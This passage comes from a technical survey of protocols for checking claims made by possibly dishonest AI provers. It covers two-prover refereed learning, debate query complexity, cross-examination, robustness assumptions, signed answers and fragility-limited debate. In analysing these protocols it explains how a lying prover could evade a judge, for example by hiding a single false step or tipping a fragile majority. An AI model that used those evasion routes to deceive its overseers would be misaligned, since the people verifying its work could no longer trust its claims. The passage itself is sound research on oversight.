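The last row holds for any protocol, whatever resources the two sides have. Suppose the auditor's scorers would give the model an average of 70%, and the owner's scorers may disagree with them on up to 1.5% of answers. The owner's average could then be anything from 68.5% to 71.5%, and everything the auditor can inspect would look the same. She therefore can't distinguish between claims that differ by only two points.

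This is a serious restriction for questions such as whether an answer is harmful. If the two sides disagree on 10% of answers, no protocol can guarantee a gap smaller than 20 points. The auditor also has to know a limit on the disagreement in advance, because the protocol doesn't check it. The score she verifies is the one the owner's scorers would give, which may not be the one she would prefer.

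Random errors are a different problem from systematic disagreement between scorers. According to Couteau and colleagues, Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser showed in September 2026 that a judge with noisy data can still verify every claim that a shallow circuit can decide, if the honest prover has noise-free data and knows the noise rate. In the other cases they considered, some of these claims cannot be verified under a standard cryptographic assumption.

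### Two provers and one experiment

*Refereed Learning*, by Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, gives the judge two provers, at least one of whom is honest. She has to choose the more accurate of two models, and each prover may be promoting one of them. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require a laboratory to synthesise the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope.

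The judge needs at most one such experiment of her own:

1. She sends both provers the same cases and asks each of them for the true results.
2. As long as their answers match, she accepts them, since at least one prover is honest.
3. The first time they differ, she does that experiment herself. She now knows which prover lied, and relies on the other one for all the remaining results.

A single prover's false label could be anywhere on the list, so the judge needed many labels to find one. With two provers, the honest one's answer shows her where to look. She can verify a model's score in the same way. For a tolerance of 0.02, the costs are of these orders, leaving out constants:

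| Who helps | Cases the judge collects | Labels she obtains herself | Labels each honest helper obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,500 | 2,500 | none |
| One prover, real cases | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| One prover, generated cases | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Two provers, real cases | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |

The second prover saves the judge 49 experiments but requires up to 2,500 more from the provers, unless they already have the results.

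The method fails if both provers report the same false result, for example because they used the same faulty instrument. It also assumes that each experiment has one fixed result. If honest laboratories sometimes get different results, or honest experts score an answer differently, the judge may mistake the honest prover for the liar and then believe everything the real liar told her. With one prover, she can allow for a known rate of disagreement, but the single-experiment method makes no such allowance.

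Canetti, Linder and Wagaman think the guarantee often still holds when both provers are self-interested, as long as they want opposite outcomes, as in the commercial system for checking computations.

### Finding the cases on which two models differ

With a tolerance of two percentage points, a judge cannot tell which of two models is better if one is wrong once in a million cases and the other twice. The judge can learn this only from cases on which the models give different answers, but might have to run both on about a million random cases to find one.

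Canetti, Linder and Wagaman solve this by having the provers find these cases for the judge. Suppose each case consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, which gives about a billion possible cases, all equally likely. One model is wrong on 1,000 cases and the other on 2,000, with no case in common, so they differ on 3,000.

The judge first needs to know that the number is 3,000. One prover states it, and the other challenges it by repeatedly halving the set of cases, as in Irving and colleagues' debate about a count. After 30 rounds, one case is left, and the judge runs both models on it. The provers then swap roles, so that each challenges the other's number. *Refereed Learning* calls this a *certifiable sum*.

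She then draws a *certifiable sample*:

1. She picks a random number from 1 to 3,000, say 1,846, and asks for the 1,846th case on which the models differ, in numerical order.
2. She runs both models on the case that a prover names, to confirm that they differ.
3. She uses a certifiable sum to check that exactly 1,845 such cases come before it.

Only one case passes these checks, so a prover can't steer the judge towards cases that favour his model. If some cases are more likely than others, she picks a random point in the running total of their probabilities instead.

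For yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the models is right whenever they differ. In this example, the worse model is wrong in two thirds of those cases. The judge draws 54 such cases, gets the true results from the provers, and chooses the model that is right more often. She chooses the better model at least 95% of the time and does at most one experiment.

The number 54 depends only on how the two error rates compare. It would be the same if the models were wrong once and twice in a billion cases. For models whose error rates are closer together, let x be the share of all cases in which only the worse model is wrong, y the share in which only the better one is, and z the share in which both are. If the worse model's error rate is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, then

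x + z > (1 + ε)(y + z), and so x > (1 + ε)y.

The worse model is therefore wrong in more than (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) of the cases on which the two models differ. For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4%, and the judge needs 2,643 of these cases to detect the difference with 95% confidence. In general, she needs on the order of 1/ε² cases, and the model she chooses has an error rate at most 1 + ε times the lower of the two. The number of bits she reads grows as 1/ε² times a polynomial in the length of a case, up to logarithmic factors.

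This method can fail if some errors are much larger than others, because most of a model's total error may come from one case that the sample misses. *Refereed Learning* therefore has the judge draw each case with a probability proportional to its normal probability times the distance between the two models' answers. If the answers are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. For each case drawn, the judge computes each model's share of their combined error, and she chooses the model with the lower average share.

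The guarantee here is weaker, since the chosen model's average error is only guaranteed to be at most 3 + ε times the better model's. The 3 comes from the triangle inequality. If the better model's average error is L and the worse model's is more than (3 + ε)L, their answers are more than (2 + ε)L apart on average. The better model's share of the combined error, averaged over cases drawn in this way, is then at most L divided by that average distance, which is less than 1/(2 + ε) and so less than half.

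### What two provers cannot save

One experiment is enough for the judge only if she can choose which one to run. Suppose she instead receives random cases with their true results, and two models agree on everything except one case, which comes up with probability η. One prover tells the truth about that case and the other says the opposite. She can't tell which is lying until the case turns up, so she needs on the order of 1/η samples.

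The judge needs as many samples if she can choose her experiments but doesn't know how likely each case is, because a liar can then say that the cases on which his model fails almost never occur. In either situation, she needs on the order of 50 samples when η is 0.02 and a million when η is one in a million. To choose the better model however small the difference, she must therefore be able both to order any experiment and to look up the probability of any case.

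The provers' work can also be enormous. If they can only run the two models and can't read their code, they may have to try almost every case to find one where the models differ. With 100 yes-or-no facts per case, that could take about 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

Reading the code doesn't help in general. *Refereed Learning* proves this with a logical formula that may or may not have a solution:

1. The first model answers "yes" if its input solves the formula and starts with a 1. The second answers "yes" if its input solves the formula and starts with a 0.
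2. Someone secretly picks one of the models at random and uses its answers as the truth.
3. If the formula has a solution, the models differ somewhere. One of them makes no errors and the other makes at least one, so the protocol has to choose the right one most of the time.
4. If the formula has no solution, both models always answer "no", and the protocol can only guess.

Anyone could therefore find out whether the formula has a solution by running the protocol several times. If, as researchers believe, this takes exponential time in the worst case, the provers or the judge must sometimes need exponential time too. The argument applies only to guarantees like 1 + ε and 3 + ε, which must hold however rare the errors are. If the judge tolerates a fixed difference of η, the provers only have to label her sample.

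The provers can also work quickly if the models are simple enough. Suppose each model uses only 10 out of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, the provers know which ones, and all cases are equally likely. Then at most 20 facts affect whether the models differ, so the provers can find every difference by trying about a million (2²⁰) combinations.

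## February 2026: counting the bits a judge must read

A judge with two provers needed at most one experiment of her own to compare AI models, but she also had to read thousands of reported results. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count everything the judge reads. They define the *debate query complexity* of a claim as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, across the input and the transcript, and still decide debates about the claim correctly.

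Alice says the claim is true and Bob says it is false. They take turns writing single bits, for a fixed number of turns. Both have unlimited computing power and can see the whole input. (One sentence in the paper's definition says they can't see it, but this is a mistake, because the proofs require that they can.) The judge then reads one bit at a time, and each bit can determine which one she reads next. She uses no randomness, and the honest debater must be able to win every time. The count includes only the bits she reads, however long the transcript is.

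### Cross-examination

The main tool comes from debates between people. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but the tub would overflow only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest one attacked by switching to the meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" that made that step true.

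Their remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to say which displacement it means without knowing which step the honest debater will attack. If it always gives the same answer, one of the two steps is false and the honest debater can attack it. If its answers vary, he can quote the contradiction to the judge. AI systems are easy to copy. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested going back to the earlier point, settling the answer and replaying the debate from there.

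Cross-examination works because the dishonest debater has to commit to the whole argument before knowing which part will be challenged. A complete written record has the same effect, provided the judge doesn't have to read all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this written form of cross-examination in 2023. Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

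### Checking one gate

Suppose a circuit of s two-input gates decides the claim, and everyone knows the circuit.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. She says that the last gate, which gives the answer, has the value 1, for "true".
2. Bob names one gate. This takes log s bits (logarithms here are to base 2, and a number of bits rounds up).
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it, and the two values that go into it. If those are facts from the input, she inspects the facts themselves. She rules for Bob if the gate's value doesn't follow from the other two, or if he named the last gate and its value is 0. Otherwise she rules for Alice.

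The judge reads log s + 3 bits. If the claim is true, an honest Alice writes down the correct values and Bob has no error to point to. If it is false, computing every gate correctly from the facts would give a final output of 0. Alice must either write that 0 or get some gate wrong, and Bob can find the wrong gate by comparing each gate's value with its inputs.

999,999 gates are enough to check the claim that an odd number of a million invoices are genuine. Each gate computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Naming a gate takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits, at most two of which are invoices. In the 2018 halving debate, she opened only one invoice but read almost 500 bits.

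### Walking down the circuit

A second method depends on the circuit's depth. Karchmer and Wigderson studied a game in which one player holds an input that makes a claim true, the other holds an input that makes it false, and they must find a place where the inputs differ. The number of bits the players need to exchange equals the depth of the shallowest circuit for the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this game into a debate.

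The circuit now has only "and" and "or" gates, with any "not" applied directly to the facts. The debaters start at the last gate and work down towards the facts. At an "or" gate, Alice chooses which of the two inputs to follow, and at an "and" gate, Bob chooses.

If the claim is true, the debate starts at a gate with value 1, and an honest Alice can keep the value at 1 at every later step. At an "or" gate with value 1, she picks an input that is 1. At an "and" gate with value 1, both inputs are 1, so the value stays 1 whichever input Bob picks. If the claim is false, Bob can keep the value at 0 in the same way. After at most d moves, where d is the depth, they reach a single fact. The judge reads their choices and inspects that fact, so she reads at most d + 1 bits.

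For the claim that all the invoices are genuine, the circuit has 20 layers of "and" gates. Bob makes every choice, in effect naming the forged invoice, and the judge reads 21 bits. The odd-count claim needs two layers of "and" and "or" gates for each layer of the earlier circuit, so the judge reads 41 bits with this method, compared with 23 with cross-examination.

A circuit of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 gates, so walking down it never saves the judge more than two bits over cross-examination, and it can require her to read far more. With n = 1,000,000 facts, a circuit that has n² gates and depth n gives a limit of 1,000,001 bits for walking down and 43 for cross-examination. The advantage of walking down is that the debaters write only d bits, whereas in cross-examination Alice must write one for every gate.

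| Claim about a million invoices | Openings needed with one prover, for a 5% chance of error | Bits that are enough with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| All are genuine | at least 900,000 | 21 |
| An odd number are genuine | at least 900,000 | 23 |
| Most are genuine, when a bare majority is | at least 450,001 | 26 |

(For the last claim, a circuit can count the genuine invoices by binary addition with about five gates per invoice, and naming one of five million gates takes 23 bits.)

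### Why she must read at least log n bits

A judge always reads the same position first. The bit she finds there determines where she looks second, so there are at most two possible second positions, four possible third positions, and so on. If she reads ℓ bits per debate, she can read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible debates.

Suppose one of the facts is in none of those places. Changing it doesn't change her ruling on any transcript, so it can't change which debater can win, and the claim can't depend on it. If a claim depends on all n facts, she must therefore be able to reach them all, so ℓ must be greater than log n. With 19 bits she could reach at most 524,287 of a million invoices, so she needs at least 20. For the claim that all the invoices are genuine, the exact number is therefore 20 or 21.

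### Debating the judge's own ruling

Many problems in PSPACE probably have no circuit of polynomial size. But each has an ordinary debate of polynomial length, which the judge can decide with a circuit of polynomial size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to this circuit. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one that is wrong. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log m + 3 bits.

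In the 2018 debate about a program with 1,000 bits of memory, the judge read about a million bits. In each round, her calculation replaces one end of the disputed stretch with the state Alice named. This takes about 6,000 gates per round, or six million over 1,000 rounds. If checking the final step takes fewer than two million more gates, she can read 26 bits instead of a million.

The judge can't repeat the trick to read even fewer bits, because describing a judge who reads ℓ bits can take a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and identifying one of those gates again takes about ℓ bits.

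The main theorem of the paper is that a judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and some advice. The advice is a string of polynomial length that may be different for each input length but must be the same for all inputs of that length. The proof has two directions:

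1. Every problem in PSPACE/poly has an ordinary debate that a circuit of polynomial size can judge. If the circuit has nᵃ gates, cross-examination takes a log n + 3 bits.
2. Now suppose a judge decides a problem by reading a log n bits. She can look in fewer than nᵃ places, so the debaters can skip any round in which she would never read anything. An honest debater just imagines some move by the opponent in that round, works out a reply and goes on to the next. At most nᵃ rounds remain. A table of polynomial length can record where the judge looks after each possible series of answers, and how she rules. With this table as advice, a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can work out who wins, as it can for any ordinary debate.

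The theorem needs the advice because debate query complexity treats each input length separately and doesn't require a way to find the right judge for each length. Suppose a claim about n invoices is true exactly when the nth computer program eventually stops. No algorithm can decide this for every n. But for each n, a judge who always says "true" or one who always says "false" is right without reading anything.

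### A judge who tosses coins

In the 1990s theorem about checkable debates, the judge reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. This doesn't contradict the log n bound, because the constant doesn't count the bits the judge reads from the input.

She also tosses coins, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that coins help very little once facts count too:

1. For each invoice i, take two archives that differ only in that invoice, with the claim true of one and false of the other.
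2. Let Alice argue as an honest debater would about the first archive, while Bob argues as an honest debater would about the second. The resulting transcript could arise with either archive, and in each case one of the debaters has been honest throughout.
3. The judge therefore has to rule for Alice in one case and for Bob in the other, on the same transcript. She can't do so without opening invoice i.
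4. For any given coin tosses, a judge who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 of the invoices. For at least 7/8 of the pairs she rules the same way both times, so she is wrong at least 7/16 of the time.

To keep her chance of error to 1/3, the judge has to read at least log n − 3 bits, or about 17 bits for a million invoices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to replace a judge who tosses coins with one who doesn't. If the first judge reads q bits of a debate whose transcript is t bits long, the second reads at most q + log(t + n) + 10 bits.

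Their theorem covers only judges who use coin flips to find a fixed ruling. For a given archive, every transcript has one right ruling, and the coin flips affect only how the judge looks for it. In the 1990s debates, the ruling itself depends on the coin flips, because a dishonest debater may pass one spot check and fail another.

Step 2 also applies to these judges. If each honest debater wins with probability at least 2/3, the rulings on the two archives must differ with probability at least 1/3. The judge must therefore be able to reach each invoice with probability at least 1/3. That takes at least 19 bits for a million invoices, so no constant number of bits is enough for archives of every size.

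### "Around 20 queries"

For an input of a million bits, verifying any claim that depends on all the bits takes at least 20 queries. The paper treats this minimum as sufficient, concluding that verification takes only "around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. The number known to be enough is higher and grows with the circuit. It is 43 for a trillion (10¹²) gates and 103 for 10³⁰ gates. A circuit of 10³⁰ gates is still polynomial in size (n⁵), but the notation O(log n) omits the exponent.

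For most claims the judge must read far more bits, by the same counting argument used for proofs of proximity. There are only about 2^(ℓ × 2^ℓ) possible judges who read ℓ bits, which is too few for most claims unless ℓ is close to n. Almost every claim about a million facts requires the judge to read about 999,980 bits, so the judge might as well read all the facts. But a few dozen bits are enough for claims that a computer could decide in practice.

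### What a larger number would prove about circuits

The bound for cross-examination also gives a lower bound on circuit size. If the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some claim, then any circuit for that claim with s gates must satisfy log s + 3 ≥ log n + 6, so it has at least 8n gates.

In 1949 Shannon showed that almost all claims need enormous circuits, but proving this for any particular claim is very hard. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the records as of February 2026. For explicit problems, researchers had proved that about 5n gates are necessary if the circuit uses "and", "or" and "not", and 3.1n if it may use every kind of two-input gate. A proof that the judge must read log n + 6 bits for some explicit problem would have broken both records. Since cross-examination works with any kind of gate, even a proof of log n + 5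 bits, which implies 4n gates, would have broken the 3.1n record.

In November 2026 an OpenAI model beat these records while solving a different problem. Its paper on matrix multiplication contains a lower bound for checking that all the numbers in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that this was the first bound for a non-trivial problem to grow faster than n. The model's computer-checked proof concerned a special kind of network. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), then proved the step to ordinary circuits in the proof checker Lean. For a list with n bits in total, the number of gates needed grows at least as fast as n × (log n)^η, where η is a positive number that nobody has yet worked out.

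A bound of 8n would therefore no longer be a record for explicit problems in general, but it would be a large advance for many of them, including 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with three variables in each clause has a solution. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves that circuits solving 3-SAT need at least about 2.4n gates when the formulas are written in binary in a particular way.

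The converse doesn't hold, because a claim that needs a large circuit may still be easy to debate. Suppose Alice says that the numbers in a list are all different, where the list has about a million (2²⁰) numbers of 40 binary digits each. Bob names two that he says are equal, and Alice names a digit in which they differ. A circuit with fewer than 2²⁷ gates can look up both digits and compare them. If the debaters then cross-examine each other about that circuit, the judge reads 30 bits, which is less than log n + 6 (about 31.3 here).

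### Costs outside the count

For the judge to read only 43 bits about a circuit with a trillion gates, Alice must write a trillion bits, and both debaters must work through all the gates. For problems in PSPACE, the honest debater may need exponential time to choose the right moves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge must read if the debaters have limited computing time.

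They also leave open what happens when the judge has to consult human opinion. A gate combines only two bits, but a lawyer judging whether a clause is fair has to read the clause. If the clause is 10,000 bits long, its length matters far more than the 40 bits needed to identify the disputed step.

The judge's single check also has to be right. Suppose she misjudges only one step in a million, but always the same steps. In an argument with a trillion steps, a dishonest Alice would then have about a million places to put a false step that the judge would accept. Bob would lose even if he pointed to the false step. Repeating the debate wouldn't help him, because the judge would make the same mistake.

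## July to October 2026: how fragile a claim may be when judgement is a black box

Cross-examination works when an honest debater can find the wrong step. If the steps are human judgements and no honest party knows which one is false, someone has to check them, and the number they must check depends on how many false answers it takes to reverse the conclusion.

In the worst case, one false answer is enough to make a claim false. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that a judge with a single prover can save no more than a constant factor in that case. ("ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which coin tosses decide the oracle's answers.) Their theorem covers programs that anyone could run, whereas the 1992 theorem about random oracles concerned claims about exponentially many answers and provers with unlimited computing power.

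For an ordinary program, a cryptographic proof lets a judge check a run of t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t, provided the liar's computing power is limited. This fails once the program consults a random oracle. The simplest case is a program that asks t questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd:

1. A liar picks one of the t questions at random. He runs the honest prover's own program, but reverses the answer to that question whenever it comes up. The program now argues for the wrong conclusion.
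2. To the judge, this looks like an honest proof in a world where that answer really is reversed. In such a world she accepts with probability at least 2/3.
3. She can notice the difference only by asking the question he picked. To accept the false claim with probability at most 1/3, she must ask it at least a third of the time, which takes at least t/3 questions.

If the program makes a million queries, the judge has to make at least 333,334 of them herself, however many messages she exchanges with the prover. A lying prover does little more work than an honest one, so assuming that his computing power is limited doesn't help her.

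Barbara and colleagues also prove a second bound, a lower bound on how much the judge must read. Suppose the prover claims that some molecule passes all of m tests. Each candidate molecule is described by m bits, and only the oracle knows the test results. Even if the judge runs many tests, the prover's messages must contain on the order of m bits. If they were much shorter, she would test only a tiny fraction of the 2ᵐ candidates across all possible conversations. A lying prover could then pick a molecule she would never test and argue as if it had passed.

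### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

A judge with one prover therefore has to assume something about the claim or about the oracle. Chen and colleagues prefer making such an assumption to relying on debate. Of the assumptions behind debate, they worry most about the assumption that one of the two debaters is truthful, since lying may not be harder than refuting a lie.

Their main assumption is that the program leading from the oracle's answers to the conclusion is *ε-robust*, meaning that the conclusion stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers change. Because a changed answer may alter which questions the program asks next, the definition lets the program recompute its later questions and counts only falsified answers towards ε.

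The simpler of their two protocols for robust programs uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the record. He can't change the record afterwards without breaking the cryptography.
2. He gives a short cryptographic proof that he knows a record with this fingerprint, and that the program, given the answers in it, asks exactly these questions and reaches the conclusion he claims.
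3. The judge picks entries at random. He reveals them, with proof that they match the fingerprint, and she puts the same questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, a judge who makes 2/ε random checks will miss all the false ones less than 14% of the time. If fewer are false, the conclusion is right anyway. For ε = 2%, she needs 149 checks to reduce that risk to 5%, however many questions the program asks.

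The other protocol also works against a liar with unlimited computing power. It treats the record as the input to a proof of proximity, but the judge has no reliable copy of the record, so she has to ask the prover for each entry she wants to see. She can check his answers with the oracle. She also has to make sure he hasn't replaced the program's questions with easier ones. She can do this with an ordinary interactive proof if no question depends on an earlier answer.

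If questions do depend on earlier answers, the prover could switch between several slightly different records. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having him first send a checksum for each level of questions. The checksum comes from an error-correcting code that gives different checksums to any two different records close to the same third record. The judge then works backwards through the levels, using a separate proof of proximity for each. With d levels, the number of questions she asks grows to about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

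She also has to read long messages. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their length is at least ε times the length of the record times the depth of the program's circuit. If ε is 2% and the circuit is more than 50 gates deep, this is longer than the record, so the prover might as well send the whole record.

### When a conclusion is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on all of their answers doesn't mean much. But the paper's opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. The conclusion that the contract is correct isn't robust, because a single bad passage would reverse it.

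They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes but does much less against a liar. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of a contract's 1,000 passages. To hide one bad passage, a liar has to falsify only 51 of the 101,000 answers, or 0.05%. The judge needs about 5,900 random checks to catch him 95% of the time, whereas asking one lawyer about every passage would take only 1,000. To help against a liar, the redundancy has to be in the argument itself, so that the conclusion still holds when some of the steps are wrong.

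The protocol also doesn't test whether the program is robust. Robustness depends on how close the true answers are to reversing the conclusion, and the judge doesn't know those answers. If 49 out of 99 papers support a finding, a prover can create a majority by lying about one more, and random checks will probably miss the lie.

The judge must also have a description of the program. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody knows how to do the task, as may happen when people train an AI system to do something they can't do themselves.

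### One question to a polynomial

The claim need not be robust if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field. In that case, the prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. G(1) is the program's first question to the oracle, G(2) is its second, and so on, and F gives the oracle's answers at the same points. The prover proves that the program reaches his conclusion with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and checks F(u) by asking the oracle the single question G(u).

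If F is wrong anywhere, it agrees with the oracle's true answers at only a few points, as in the sum-check protocol. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of at least 2¹²⁸ elements, the liar's chance of escaping detection is less than one in 10³⁰, provided he can't break the cryptography.

But G(u) is hardly ever a real question, so this method can't use human judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest applying it to a database such as the web, since a low-degree polynomial can represent any database. The judge would then generally need someone she trusts to read the whole database and compute the polynomial's value.

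### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose another way around the impossibility result. Whoever answers the questions attaches to each answer a digital signature that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short cryptographic proof that the signatures are valid and that the answers lead to his conclusion. The judge doesn't have to ask any questions, and the method works even when one answer can reverse the conclusion.

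The signer must sign only genuine answers, keep the signing key secret, and answer every question the program asks. If the program needs a million human judgements, people have to make all of them, whereas in a debate the AI systems can predict most of them. Signatures are therefore more useful for databases and laboratory results than for saving experts' time.

Signatures can also protect secrets. A company could use them to prove that laboratory tests support its claims about a drug without revealing the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general without signatures, because the judge herself may have to ask about the molecule. They also prove that adding a second debater doesn't help.

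| One-prover method | Questions the judge asks | Liar's computing power | What she must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and random checks | About 3/ε | Limited | The program is ε-robust |
| Proofs of proximity, d levels of questions | About d/ε | Unlimited | The program is ε-robust |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | Limited | The oracle can answer at points that are not real questions |
| Signed answers | None | Limited | A trustworthy signer has answered every question |

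### A debate with a limit on fragility

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues doesn't need a written program, and it checks how fragile an argument is instead of assuming it is robust. Alice builds the argument during the debate. The parties agree beforehand only on a rule for combining answers, such as "a claim is true if most of its sub-claims are", the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on the fractional block sensitivity of each step. A debater who proposes a split loses if people can't easily confirm that it is valid.

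1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. If the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give her answer to the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights from the dual linear program, and the debate continues on it.
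5. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer was right.

The judge can check Bob's claim in step 3, because he can show her sets of sub-claims that would each reverse the conclusion, with weights that satisfy the first linear program and add up to more than ρ. He needs at most q sets. Finding the weights may be harder. For a majority vote, they follow from symmetry, but for a complicated rule the dual program can have a condition for almost all 2^q subsets of the sub-claims. So either the rule must be simple or q must be small.

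In their example, an AI agent has written a paper in quantitative social science, and Alice says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified because 66 of 99 published papers support it. If only 49 do, she has lied about 17 papers. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, with equal weight on each, so the chance that he picks one she lied about is 17/66, or just over a quarter. If Alice instead admits that only 49 papers support the assumption, she contradicts her own answer. If she says that 50 do, Bob objects that the argument is too fragile. A lie about a single paper, which could defeat the random checks of Chen and colleagues, therefore fails here.

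### How often Bob catches a lie

Suppose the original claim is false and Alice says it is true. The proof that she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) follows the debate down one level at a time:

1. Alice's answers to the sub-claims lead to a false conclusion, so the wrong ones form a sensitive block. As with a ledger, Bob's sampling rule picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.
2. The debate is now about another claim that she has answered wrongly, so the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the person who judges the last sub-claim finds a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). If Alice breaks a rule on the way down, she has already lost.

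Suppose claims are split into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final claims. If the limit is ρ = 4, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average. The judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice ever loses.

| At each step, the conclusion rests on | Limit ρ | ρ³ | Debates that catch a liar 95% of the time | Fewest human judgements any checker needs for a 5% chance of error |
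|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 sub-claims, where a majority is enough | 4 | 64 | 191 | 53 |
| 50 of 99, where a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 | 112,500 |
| All 99 | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million | 873,270 |

(In the last two rows, the judge would do better to check each of the 125,000 or 970,299 final claims once.)

In the first row, people judge only 191 final claims, but they also have to read the lists of sub-claims. Even if Alice gives the same lists every time, 191 debates can involve up to 258 lists with 25,542 sub-claims in total. A computer can count her votes, but someone has to confirm that each list is a valid way to split the claim above it.

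An honest Alice needs to know the answers to only 297 sub-claims in each debate. In the protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover would have to work out all 970,299 final answers before the judge checked any. The judge would also need more checks. A liar has to falsify at least 17³ = 4,913 final answers, or about 0.5% of them, and it takes 591 checks to find a false one with 95% probability. Bob needs fewer checks because he never checks evidence that Alice doesn't rely on.

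The proof also works with a different limit for each step. Suppose the first step needs all 99 of its sub-claims, and the two steps below it each have ρ = 4. Bob still catches a lie at least once in 99 × 4 × 4 = 1,584 debates on average. If the limit were 4 at every step, Alice would lose as soon as she made the first split. Limiting the product instead would let her use one fragile step, which could matter if, as UK AISI's researchers expect, most real arguments contain one.

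### Why honesty pays for both debaters

If a claim is true and Alice has an argument within the limit, she wins every debate by telling the truth. If the claim is false, Bob will almost certainly expose her after on the order of ρ^d × log n debates by using his sampling rule. Both strategies work on every individual question, however the other player plays, so Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob needed a strategy designed for the particular Alice he faced, and the guarantee held only on average over many questions.

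Following the sampling rule is a dominant strategy for Bob only in the repeated debate. In a single debate, if he knew that Alice always lied about the first sub-claim, he would do better to pick that one. A lying Alice may still win 63 out of 64 single debates when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. A system in training would therefore get only slightly more reward for honesty than for lying, and the difference shrinks with each added level, as it does in prover-estimator debate.

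Alice can also lose when she is right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her claim is true, but Bob can object to the only honest argument she has. If she loses this way, the judge learns that her argument is too fragile, but not whether her claim is true.

Bob doesn't have to know anything about the papers. A computer that solves linear programs and tosses coins could play his part, which would turn the debate into a one-prover proof. A real opponent is useful if he can recognise a false sub-claim, because he can then pick one at every level and win the first debate, even if the argument is as fragile as possible.

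### Why about ρ^d questions are necessary

Li and colleagues also prove that if no honest party knows where the lie is, no other protocol can work with far fewer questions. Suppose the whole tree of claims is visible, all the final questions are different, and every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ when the answers are true. A *checker* asks at most m of the final questions, choosing each after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, and may communicate with Alice without limit.

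1. For each final question, take the probability that the checker asks it when all of Alice's answers are true. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Add them up separately under each of the q sub-claims at the top. By the argument for a single ledger, some set of these sub-claims would reverse the main conclusion if all of them changed, and yet has at most 1/ρ of the total beneath it.
3. Do the same inside each sub-claim in that set, and continue down to the final questions. Each level reduces the total by another factor of at least ρ.
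4. The result is a set of final questions that the checker asks with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the answers to all of them reverses the chosen claims at every level, and so the main conclusion.
5. Now suppose those answers really are reversed, and Alice argues as she did before. The checker notices no difference unless it asks one of those questions.

As with a ledger, a 5% chance of error therefore requires m to be at least 0.9 × ρ^d, which gives the last column of the table. (For the 66 papers, the exact value of ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.)

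The number m counts Bob's questions and the judge's together, so the theorem doesn't imply that the judge has to do a lot of work. Li and colleagues point out that the earlier protocol with an agreed program would still let her ask only one question. But the honest debaters would then have to go through the whole tree, so their work would grow as q^d. If they can't do that much work, they can't tell her which fact to check.

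If Bob can predict how people would answer his questions, he doesn't have to take up their time. For three levels with ρ = 50, he needs at least 112,500 predictions, which a computer might well manage. For ten levels he needs about 9 × 10¹⁶, which is far too many, but if ρ is 4, ten levels take fewer than a million.

### What the lower bound leaves open

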